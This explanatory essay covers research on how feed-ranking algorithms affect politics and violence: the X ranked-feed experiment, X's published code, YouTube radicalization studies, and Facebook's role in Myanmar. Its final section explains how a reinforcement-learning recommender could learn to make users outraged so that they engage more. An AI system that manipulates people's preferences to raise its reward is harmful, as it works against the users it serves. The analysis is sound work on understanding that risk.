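The participants were a tiny fraction of the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States. Their friends kept the usual ranking, so a person with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the ranked feed and shared. In the like-minded experiment, Facebook could choose only among posts from participants' friends, groups and Pages, and most of the people behind those sources had been reading and writing under the old ranking. Both problems make the experiences of the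 treatment and control groups more alike, which tends to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of changing the feed for everybody.

Comparing individual users can miss effects that spread through their friends, as an earlier Facebook experiment on voting shows. Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

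Effects on polarization may not spread the way effects on turnout do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that effects can also dampen one another as they spread, but they expect experiments on individuals to underestimate the size of effects in most cases. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the 2020 results as proof that ranking is harmless to society, but it is not evidence of harm.

A better design would assign whole groups of connected friends to the same feed. Social media companies have long tested their own products this way, but the 2020 project assigned people individually. Assigning groups requires many more participants for the same precision, because what happens to one member of a group affects the others. It would still miss the effect that Polish and Spanish parties described after 2018, because a politician writes for the whole electorate and will not change style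 for a few scattered groups of friends. To measure that effect, a company would have to change the ranking objective for an entire country, keep it in place long enough for parties and newspapers to adapt, and compare the result with similar countries where it had changed nothing.

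## X in 2023: switching the ranked feed on

The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020 only took ranking away from people who were used to it. An experiment on X in the summer of 2023 also switched the ranked feed on for people who had not been using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that after about seven weeks these people held more conservative opinions on several issues in the news. Switching the ranked feed off for its regular users did not change their opinions.

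### One experiment, two directions

Because X let its users choose between the two feeds, the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help or permission. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, asked which feed they normally used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and answering a second survey, which 4,965 of them completed. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

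Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed. Of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked one and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
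| Find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the ranked feed on raised these figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points before rounding. The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. Switching it on also moved an index of all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the ranked feed off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

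Neither switch had a significant effect on people's party loyalties or affective polarization, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 0.05 SD. Well-being did not change significantly either, but for people who switched on, the margin of error was about 0.07 SD, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook. The researchers suggest that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026).

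### Why the effect might outlast the ranking

The researchers found the difference between switching on and switching off "very surprising at first". They explain it by the accounts people follow.

To see what the ranking changed, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each person's ranked and chronological feeds. Several hundred did so. A language model, Llama 3, then labelled the posts.

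| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| All conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| All liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The ranked feed raised the share of conservative posts slightly, by two or three in every hundred, and liberal posts still outnumbered them almost two to one. It cut news by much more. Roland Hodler, one of the researchers, said it was shocking to see activists' "simplistic and often polarizing statements" promoted over good journalism.

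People who saw more of these activists then began to follow some of them. Among participants who had been using the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Conservative activists also made up a larger share of the accounts that the switched group followed, by 0.18 standard deviations, while liberal activists' share did not change significantly. This is the least certain step in the explanation, because only 270 people in the switched group shared their account names, so the gap of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people.

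Users keep following an account until they unfollow it, whichever feed they use. The extension also captured the chronological feeds that people who had switched to the ranked feed would have seen if they had switched back. In those feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning ranking off would therefore have removed only some of the posts that ranking had led people to.

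The same reasoning could explain why switching the ranked feed off had no effect. Its regular users had probably followed such accounts long before the experiment, and they kept following them. Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 may have been in the same position. Leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that it has had some political effects. People who left Facebook before the 2018 elections became less polarized. Leaving in 2020 reduced reported support for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

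The first table also fits this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the ranked feed on gave almost the same answers as its long-time users, as one would expect if ranking had already shifted the long-time users. But the two groups also differ in age and education, so the match may be partly chance.

No participant in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, although Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology wrote that the new following patterns lasted after people returned to the chronological feed. The researchers inferred that the patterns would last by comparing different groups of people. A third phase that returned the 580 people to the chronological feed for a few months would have tested this directly.

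### A small group of unusual users

The three main results have p-values of 0.023, 0.022 and 0.009. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feed had no effect. The 95% ranges are wide, running from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities, 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations and 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky.

The combined index is the best evidence that these differences did not arise by chance, since it uses all the opinion questions at once and has a p-value of 0.004. It would remain significant after a strict correction for the study's seven summary measures, but would be borderline if the correction also counted both directions of switching. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. The 95% range for the index is 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

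Group size does not explain why switching off had no effect. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the index would have moved 0.12 SD in a liberal direction. The estimated effect of switching off, which came from the larger group, was 0.02 SD in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

A harder problem is that people who had been using the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default. They were slightly older than users of the ranked feed, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. When the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, the results held. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one. Many of the chronological-feed users had presumably used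 the ranked feed before, so the experiment did not measure their first exposure to it.

The effect also seems to have been confined to Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare parties reliably. Democrats' opinions barely changed, even though the conservative share of the political posts in their feeds rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. In Republicans' and independents' feeds, it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. The increase in conservative posts therefore can't fully explain the effect. People may have to be receptive already, or seeing less news may matter more than seeing more activism.

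Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four outside researchers. They praised the study's rigour but warned against applying its result to other countries. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra added that the study does not show that all social networks influence opinion in the same way. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo said it did not demonstrate "massive manipulation", but pointed out that journalists and politicians pass on what they read on X to people who never use it.

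### A chosen slant or a by-product

Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome, another of the four researchers, thinks the ranking promotes whatever political content gets the most engagement, and that this content was more conservative in America in 2023. Some readers may suspect instead that Elon Musk had tilted the feed, since he had owned the platform for about nine months when the experiment began and endorsed Trump a year later.

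The slant predates Musk's ownership, which supports this reading. Before the sale, Twitter researchers and outside academics compared ranked and chronological feeds in an experiment on about 2 million users. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries.

The objective in use around the time of the 2023 experiment also rewarded argument. According to documentation Twitter released that March, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and 150 times as much if the post's author then engaged with the reply. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noticed the resemblance to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions". The content of the feeds is also consistent with a ranking that rewarded argument.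 The ranking promoted activists on both sides, and it cut liberal news by 56% and conservative news by 59%. Because the chronological feeds contained much more liberal news, these similar percentage cuts removed more liberal posts.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) tested the by-product explanation with the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023. The researchers matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many people saw each account in each feed. Right-leaning accounts gained from ranking, even in Democrats' feeds. But they also posted more material that stirred up conflict, and Musk had replied to or reposted more of them. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, leaning right brought no advantage.

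That result does not fully rule out political bias in the ranking, because left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments. The study is also observational, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were already gaining attention.

Musk had also interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about twice as many as expected by chance, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. If an owner's account has exceptional reach, the ranking can spread his preferences without any rule about politics.

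Of the 376 matched participants, 94 saw Musk's posts in their chronological feeds and 179 saw them in their ranked feeds. The second most visible account in the ranked feeds, the US president's, reached 68. Platformer alleged that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's posts, which he denied. Such a change would explain his unusual reach, but the enormous number of likes and replies his posts attract might also explain it, because a feed ranked for engagement would show them to people who don't follow him. Twitter's 2023 code contained markers for posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans, but Efstratiou and colleagues think the markers were probably for testing and monitoring.

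Some boosts were certainly deliberate. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts that paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for readers who didn't. The preference was commercial, but it could have political effects if one side bought more checkmarks. Efstratiou and colleagues found no gain in visibility for paying accounts in February 2023, so a multiplier in published code is a poor guide to what users saw.

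Later audits also found a slant without establishing its cause. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 automated accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and found that new accounts' default feeds leaned right. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reported that the default feed over-represented parties at both extremes. Musk, who was supporting the far-right AfD, was the most frequently shown user. The study attributed the pattern partly to engagement and partly to unknown factors linked to party affiliation.

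The evidence so far suggests that the general slant is mainly a by-product of the ranking objective, while the reason for Musk's own reach is still unclear. Whether the slant was intended matters less once a company knows about it. Twitter's researchers had documented it before the sale, so anyone who has since kept an objective that produces it has, in a sense, chosen it.

The experiment is also relevant to François Chollet's warning about deliberate control of opinion. A modest change in what people read shifted some of their views within two months, though apparently nobody designed the feed to persuade those particular people. An owner who tried to persuade them might achieve more. But the experiment gives no evidence that a feed can quickly turn members of one party into members of the other.

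### What X's code leaves out

X published the code for its new transformer-based ranker on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code can show where a political slant might enter the feed now, but it cannot explain the results from 2023, when participants used a different system.

None of the fifteen actions the ranker predicts concerns a post's politics. In the published design, a political slant would therefore have to come from the selection of candidates, the filters or the predictions. The predictions are the hardest to check, because the model learns to make them from users' past behaviour. If an earlier version of the feed had promoted one person's posts, users would have responded to those posts more often, and a model trained on those responses could keep favouring that person's posts after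 the boost was removed.

X has not released the model that ranks its users' feeds. The May 2026 release included a miniature, two-layer version that lets outsiders run the whole process from retrieval to ranking. Outsiders can tell from the weights that emerged in August how much a predicted reply counts, but not whose posts the real model expects people to reply to.

Bekavac and Mayer found similar gaps in older code that X updated in September 2025. They traced each ranking decision backwards from the finished feed and identified 13 points where the code relied on something X had withheld, including the ranking models and the working values of 30 weights. They also found that X's language model, Grok, could label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. But outsiders cannot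 confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning serious risks to society such as damage to elections or public debate. These duties cover risks from the design of a recommender system, so the European Commission would not have to prove that X intended a slant. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The fine concerned the paid checkmark, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

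In January 2026 the Commission extended the case to the risks of X's recommender systems, including the move to a Grok-based ranker, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok's sexualized images at the same time. On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described that investigation as a test of whether the Commission can enforce the Act.

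Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off. The same method would work for the author's name or party, and the new ranker makes such comparisons easier because it scores each post without reference to the other candidates. If posts scored much higher with Musk's name on them, that could still mean only that people are more likely to respond to them. To tell this apart from a deliberate boost, investigators would also need X's records of who changed the system, when and why.

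## Radicalization on YouTube and violence in Myanmar: how far ranking is to blame

Switching on X's ranked feed moved opinions on current issues by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Critics have accused feeds of much worse: turning ordinary YouTube viewers into extremists, and helping to bring about the mass killing of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Both accusations are hard to test because people can also reach extreme material without a recommendation. Someone who watches a white nationalist's video, for example, may have searched for it, subscribed to the channel or followed a link from another site. The company hosts the video in every case, but a better ranking objective would help mainly when the person would not have watched it without the recommendation.

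### How YouTube came to maximize watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. YouTube admitted that this rewarded misleading or titillating thumbnails, and said it would instead suggest the videos that most increased viewing time, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported that it changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and its search results some months later. Views fell by 20% at once, according to YouTube, but people spent more time watching.

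This objective counts later views, so it is closer than X's formula to the kind of objective Stuart Russell worried about. YouTube has since experimented with reinforcement learning, which can optimize for such longer-term goals.

By 2016 a neural network was ranking the videos, and Google's engineers had found a neat way to make it predict watch time. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog post on their paper, calls it weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, meaning the number of people who click divided by the number who don't. The engineers weighted each click by how long the person then watched, so the model learned a different ratio:

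weighted odds = total minutes watched ÷ number of people who did not click

This is close to the average minutes watched per person shown the video, because few people click on any one suggestion. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos to 1,000 people.

| | Misleading thumbnail | Honest documentary |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 100 | 40 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 0.11 | 0.04 |
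| Weighted odds | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Actual minutes per person shown the video | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video above the documentary, and ranking by watch time reverses the order. But a conspiracy theorist's video would rank just as high by watch time if it held people's attention for ten minutes.

YouTube also came to see watch time as a flawed proxy. In its 2021 account of the system, it said it did not want people to regret what they had watched, and described a measure called "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that people rate four or five stars out of five in surveys. YouTube said in January 2019 that it was already using these surveys, before it made the changes that year for which it is better known.

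Viewer surveys do little to curb extremism, because a person who believes the Earth is flat may give a flat-earth video five stars. In January 2019 YouTube therefore began to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos containing harmful misinformation, such as fake cures, even if viewers rated them highly. Up to nine outside evaluators judge each sampled video, and a model trained on their judgements classifies the rest. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports that by the autumn, after more than 30 changes, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70%.

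The 70% figure comes from the company, and outsiders can't see which videos were counted. The figure also leaves out recommendations from channels people subscribe to, which is a major omission.

### Who watches extremist channels

In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She described recommendations that led from videos of Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants, and from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. Early research offered some support. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined comments by nearly 6 million users and found that people who commented on milder right-wing channels often moved on to more extreme ones, although they could not tell from comments whether recommendations had led people there.

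Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, also recorded recommendations. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed beside them. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's and Candace Owens's, and "extremist" channels, such as the white supremacist David Duke's.

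Only 15% of participants watched a video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. About 85% of views of extremist videos, and 93% of views of alternative ones, came from people who subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind. Roughly half of the views of each kind came directly after the viewer visited a page outside YouTube, such as another social network.

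Chen and colleagues then applied four conditions, one after another, to count "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead people to more extreme channels than they would otherwise encounter.

| Condition added | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme kind of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
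| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row is more reassuring as a share of views than as a share of people. It amounts to one view in ten thousand, while 3% of American adults is more than 7 million people. But a single click from a cooking video to Joe Rogan meets all four conditions, and few people would call that radicalization. Only 1% of participants followed such a path to an extremist channel.

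The table also excludes people who had already subscribed, some of whom may have found those channels through recommendations years earlier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their count a lower bound. They also found that people who expressed more hostility to women in a 2018 survey were more likely to watch these channels in 2020. This is consistent with people seeking out what they already agree with, but YouTube could have helped form those attitudes before 2018.

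When someone was watching an alternative video, 48% of the suggestions beside it led to other alternative videos. For extremist videos, 41% of the suggestions led to other extremist videos. So in 2020 the ranking rarely introduced people to these channels, but it often recommended more such videos to people who were already watching them.

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* collected 3,362 videos that volunteers in 91 countries regretted watching, and 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. Mozilla concluded that the algorithm was the problem. But YouTube has said that recommendations account for about 70% of all viewing time, so we would expect a figure of roughly 71% even if recommended videos were no more regrettable than others.

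### Accounts that only follow recommendations

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tested what recommendations add by comparing automated accounts that copied a real person's viewing with accounts that let YouTube choose. The viewing histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three watched only recommendations. One of these three always chose the top suggestion beside each video, another chose a random one from the same list, and the third chose a random one from the homepage.

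The researchers ran this for 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right material. They scored each video by its channel's political leaning, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had chosen. The baseline gap was 0.016 (0.2 SD) for random sidebar suggestions, 0.029 (0.4 SD) for the top suggestion and 0.047 (0.6 SD) for the homepage. Each far-right video in the person's earlier history widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003. At the higher rate, thirty such videos would add about 1 SD.

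YouTube's recommendations also adapted fairly quickly when viewing habits changed. When accounts with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though some remained on the homepage even after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly explain what they watch. That goes a little too far, because recommendations had partly shaped the real viewing histories. If YouTube had introduced someone to a far-right channel in 2018, the method would count that person's later loyalty to it as a preference. The accounts also clicked on suggestions regardless of content. If two of twenty suggestions are extreme, an account choosing at random picks an extreme one a tenth of the time, whereas a person looking for them could pick one every time.

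Other audits have found more bias. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reports an audit of YouTube using 100,000 automated accounts. The site directed right-wing users towards ideologically extreme videos, though each suggestion was only slightly more extreme than the last. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues studied 361 real users after the 2020 election and found that those who doubted the result were more likely to be recommended videos about election fraud.

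These findings are compatible with the bots' results, because YouTube can recommend more extreme videos to a right-wing viewer than to a centrist and still recommend milder ones than the right-wing viewer would have picked. The comparison with viewers' own choices will do little to reassure a critic who thinks the company should not recommend fraud stories to people who already believe them.

### Twenty-three minutes of slanted suggestions

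All of these studies measured what people saw. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommended videos changed people's minds in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, up to four times. For a randomly chosen half of them, three of the suggestions shared the political slant of the video they had just seen and one opposed it. The other half got two of each. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with a liberal or conservative video chosen at random. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

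The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The experiments measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Of twelve comparisons across the three experiments, two were statistically significant, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. If each question has five possible answers, a shift of 0.05 equals one person in five moving one step to the right on every question.

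The fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, simulated a rabbit hole on the minimum wage. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the series was liberal or conservative, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

Liu and colleagues point out that their participants' average of 23 minutes with the material is far longer than in most persuasion experiments. It is still very short compared with years of viewing. For ethical reasons, they also avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccines, so they tested for radicalization on topics where it would matter less.

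### Most viewers and the few at the extremes

There is fairly strong evidence that YouTube's ranking has not radicalized most people, at least since 2019. Ordinary viewers seldom see extremist recommendations, seldom follow them, and do not change their opinions much after a session of slanted ones. There is less evidence for the period before 2019. Hosseinmardi and others studied browsing records from 2016 to 2019 and found that people did not, on average, watch more radical videos over time, but those records didn't include the recommendations.

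There is much less evidence about the few people who are already drawn to extremes. Suppose that 0.6% of people are susceptible, the same share that accounted for most extremist viewing in 2020. A random sample of 8,883 would include about 53 of them. With half in each group, the margin of error for the effect on their opinions would be about 0.54 standard deviations (SD), so even a large effect could go unnoticed. If slanted recommendations shifted their views by a full SD and did not affect anyone else, the average for the whole sample would move by 0.006 SD, which no experiment of this kind could detect.

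The bots provide the best evidence on this group, because the researchers oversampled heavy viewers of far-right channels. But the most extreme group contained only 17 viewing histories, and the bots could show only what YouTube would offer such people, not how watching it would affect them.

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (March 2026), Chandio and Nithyanand asked 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, whether they would support illegal or violent action for causes such as abortion or immigration. They had enough viewing data for 52 people who had become markedly more willing to support such action and 286 who had changed little. The first group watched videos with 7% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than the second. But the anger in what the first group watched declined over the year, whereas it should have risen if they were being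 drawn down a rabbit hole of increasingly extreme videos.

The channels that this group watched most intensively used 40% more angry language than channels it watched less. Most were news channels, including CNN and MSNBC as well as Fox and Ben Shapiro's. When these channels became angrier, their keenest viewers tended to watch angrier videos about three days later. The channels also tended to become angrier after these viewers watched angrier videos. Chandio and Nithyanand read this as a feedback loop between producers and viewers, which resembles what political parties told Facebook about its 2018 formula. The statistics are suggestive at best, because only six of the 24 relationships tested were significant and the researchers reported whichever time lag gave the most significant result. They also had no record of the recommendations, so they can't say what part ranking played in the loop.

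If the main problem is a small, loyal audience, changing what the ranking system optimizes for may achieve little. Subscribers to an extremist channel would find its videos even in a chronological feed. YouTube would have to decide separately whether to host the channel, let it earn advertising revenue or recommend it to people who already subscribe, because optimizing for viewing time or satisfaction does not settle those questions.

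### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. For years before that, soldiers, nationalist monks and ordinary users had called the Rohingya dogs, invaders and rapists on Facebook, the only part of the internet that many people in Myanmar used.

In 2018, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission conservatively estimated that 10,000 people had died in Myanmar and said that the army's leaders should be investigated for genocide. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters that March that social media had played a "determining role". The mission was more cautious in its written report. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and the company's response slow and ineffective, but asked for an independent inquiry into how far posts had led to violence.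 Facebook had not given the mission figures on the spread of hate speech in the country.

The mission had seen the moderation fail firsthand. A Facebook post branded a human rights defender a traitor for talking to the mission's investigators. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rules. Facebook removed the post weeks later, after the mission had gone through a contact at the company, but by then other users had copied it.

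Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility and published it that November. The consultants also found that people had used the platform to incite violence. They focused on the company's rules, its enforcement and conditions in the country, where many people were new to the internet and much Burmese text used a non-standard encoding that was hard for software to read. The company accepted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent this. In August it had removed the army chief and other military figures, whose pages and accounts had almost 12 million followers, and said it had been "too slow to act". Facebook also reported that its systems now found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone complained, up from 13% in late 2017.

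Amnesty International's main charge in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) was that Facebook's ranking algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. It argued that a company whose systems promote a post bears more responsibility than one that merely fails to delete it. This is a good distinction, but Amnesty had far better evidence that Facebook had failed to delete posts. In mid-2014, for instance, Facebook had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar.

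Its evidence on ranking came largely from the documents that Frances Haugen leaked, most of which describe Facebook as a whole. In a 2019 memo, employees wrote that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. One document from 2020 does concern Myanmar. More than 70% of the views of a video featuring Ashin Wirathu, a monk notorious for inciting hatred of Muslims, had come from Facebook suggesting it after another video. Those viewers had not searched for it, so the figure is evidence that Facebook amplified the video. But it dates from three years after the massacres, and without the figure for an average video we can't tell whether 70% was unusual.

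Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula, a popular explanation for the violence, can't have contributed to the army's campaign, because Facebook introduced it in January 2018, five months after the campaign began. The older ranking also rewarded engagement and very probably gave some hateful posts more reach than a chronological feed would have, though how much more is unknown. A chronological feed favors frequent posters, so it might have suited the army too, which had hundreds of people running pages, some of them disguised as fan pages for pop stars. Facebook had one moderator who could read Burmese, so it would have had a serious problem under any ranking objective.

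Meta could do the most to settle the question, since it may still have records of how particular posts spread. It responded to Amnesty's report by saying that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's army accountable and that its safety work in the country followed advice from local groups. It had earlier refused Rohingya refugees' request to fund a $1 million education project in the camps, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

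Refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for at least $150 billion. American law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so their lawyers argued that the algorithm was a defective product and asked the court to apply Burmese law if Meta invoked that protection. The case has not led to a trial on what the ranking did. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a similar claim about Facebook's part in killings during Ethiopia's civil war.

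### Outages in Germany and a festival in Texas

The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz have come closest to measuring the effect of social media on violence. Nobody will ever run an experiment on whether a feed causes massacres, so they used chance technical and historical events as natural experiments.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021) studied attacks on refugees in Germany. It counted weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, and estimated how heavily people in each municipality used Facebook, partly from the followers of Nutella's page, which has no obvious politics. In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks rose more in places where people used Facebook more. Some other difference between the places could account for this, but the pattern weakened or disappeared when Facebook or the local internet connection failed, which is hard to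 explain unless Facebook itself was contributing.

In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook in Myanmar and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. The violence subsided after the authorities blocked the site, but they had also imposed a curfew, so it is unclear how much the block helped.

Müller and Schwarz studied Twitter's effect on hate crimes in the United States using the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Twitter first became popular in March 2007. Counties that happened to have more festival followers who joined Twitter that month had more Twitter users years later. After Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in June 2015, hate crimes against Muslims rose more in those counties. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023) estimates that the increase was about a third larger where Twitter use was one standard deviation higher.

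These studies give good reason to believe that social media can contribute to violence, but like the studies of people who left Facebook, they measure the effect of the whole platform. An outage also cuts off the private messages in which people might plan an attack, and a follower of the AfD's page could have read its posts in any order. Twitter's feed was still chronological by default for about the first eight months of Trump's campaign, so its ranking cannot explain any rise in hate crimes during that time.

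## Recommender systems that learn to change their users

Most of the rankers described so far score a post by how a user is likely to respond to it. Some companies have also tried reinforcement learning, with reward summed over a sequence of recommendations. The difference matters because what people see can change what they want, an effect called a preference shift. A ranker trained on the next click may cause a preference shift by accident, but it gets no reward for one that increases engagement later. Training on weeks of engagement rewards any shift that makes the user easier to engage, so the system can learn to produce such shifts. Stuart Russell's warning about feeds assumes this kind of system.

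### How outrage can win over several steps

Suppose a system shows a user one post at a time, either mild or outraged. A mild post gets 0.6 clicks on average. The first outraged post gets only 0.4, but reading it changes the user, and every later outraged post gets 0.9.

| Steps counted | Clicks from mild posts | Clicks from outraged posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

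A system trained to maximize clicks over one step shows the mild post, but one trained over two or more steps shows outrage, because losing 0.2 clicks now gains 0.3 at every later step. The system can learn this from only a record of which sequences earned more clicks, without a concept of anger or an instruction to make the user angry.

The number of steps it has to count depends on how quickly people change. If it takes k outraged posts to change the user, outrage wins over n steps when

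0.4k + 0.9(n − k) > 0.6n

which means that n must be more than five thirds of k. The 2023 experiment on X found a change in opinions after about seven weeks. If a shift took that long and clicks followed this pattern, training would favour it only when it counted clicks over about twelve weeks or more.

A one-step system can still reach the same result by chance. Recommenders show some posts partly at random, to learn how people respond. If one of those posts expresses outrage and changes the user, outrage now gets 0.9 clicks, and the one-step system will show it from then on. But it will not keep showing posts that get fewer clicks to change the user.

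### The formal version

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- The state s is the user's current condition, including their preferences.
- The action a is the post, or set of posts, that the system shows.
- The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that seeing a moves the user from state s to state s′.
- The reward r is a number for how the user responded, such as 1 for a click.
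- The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future.

The system searches for the way of choosing posts that maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

up to the horizon, the last step that counts. When γ is 0, only the next response counts. In the example, if there is no fixed horizon, outrage wins when γ to the power k is greater than 0.4. With γ at 0.9, outrage therefore wins if it takes up to eight posts to change the user, and loses if it takes nine.

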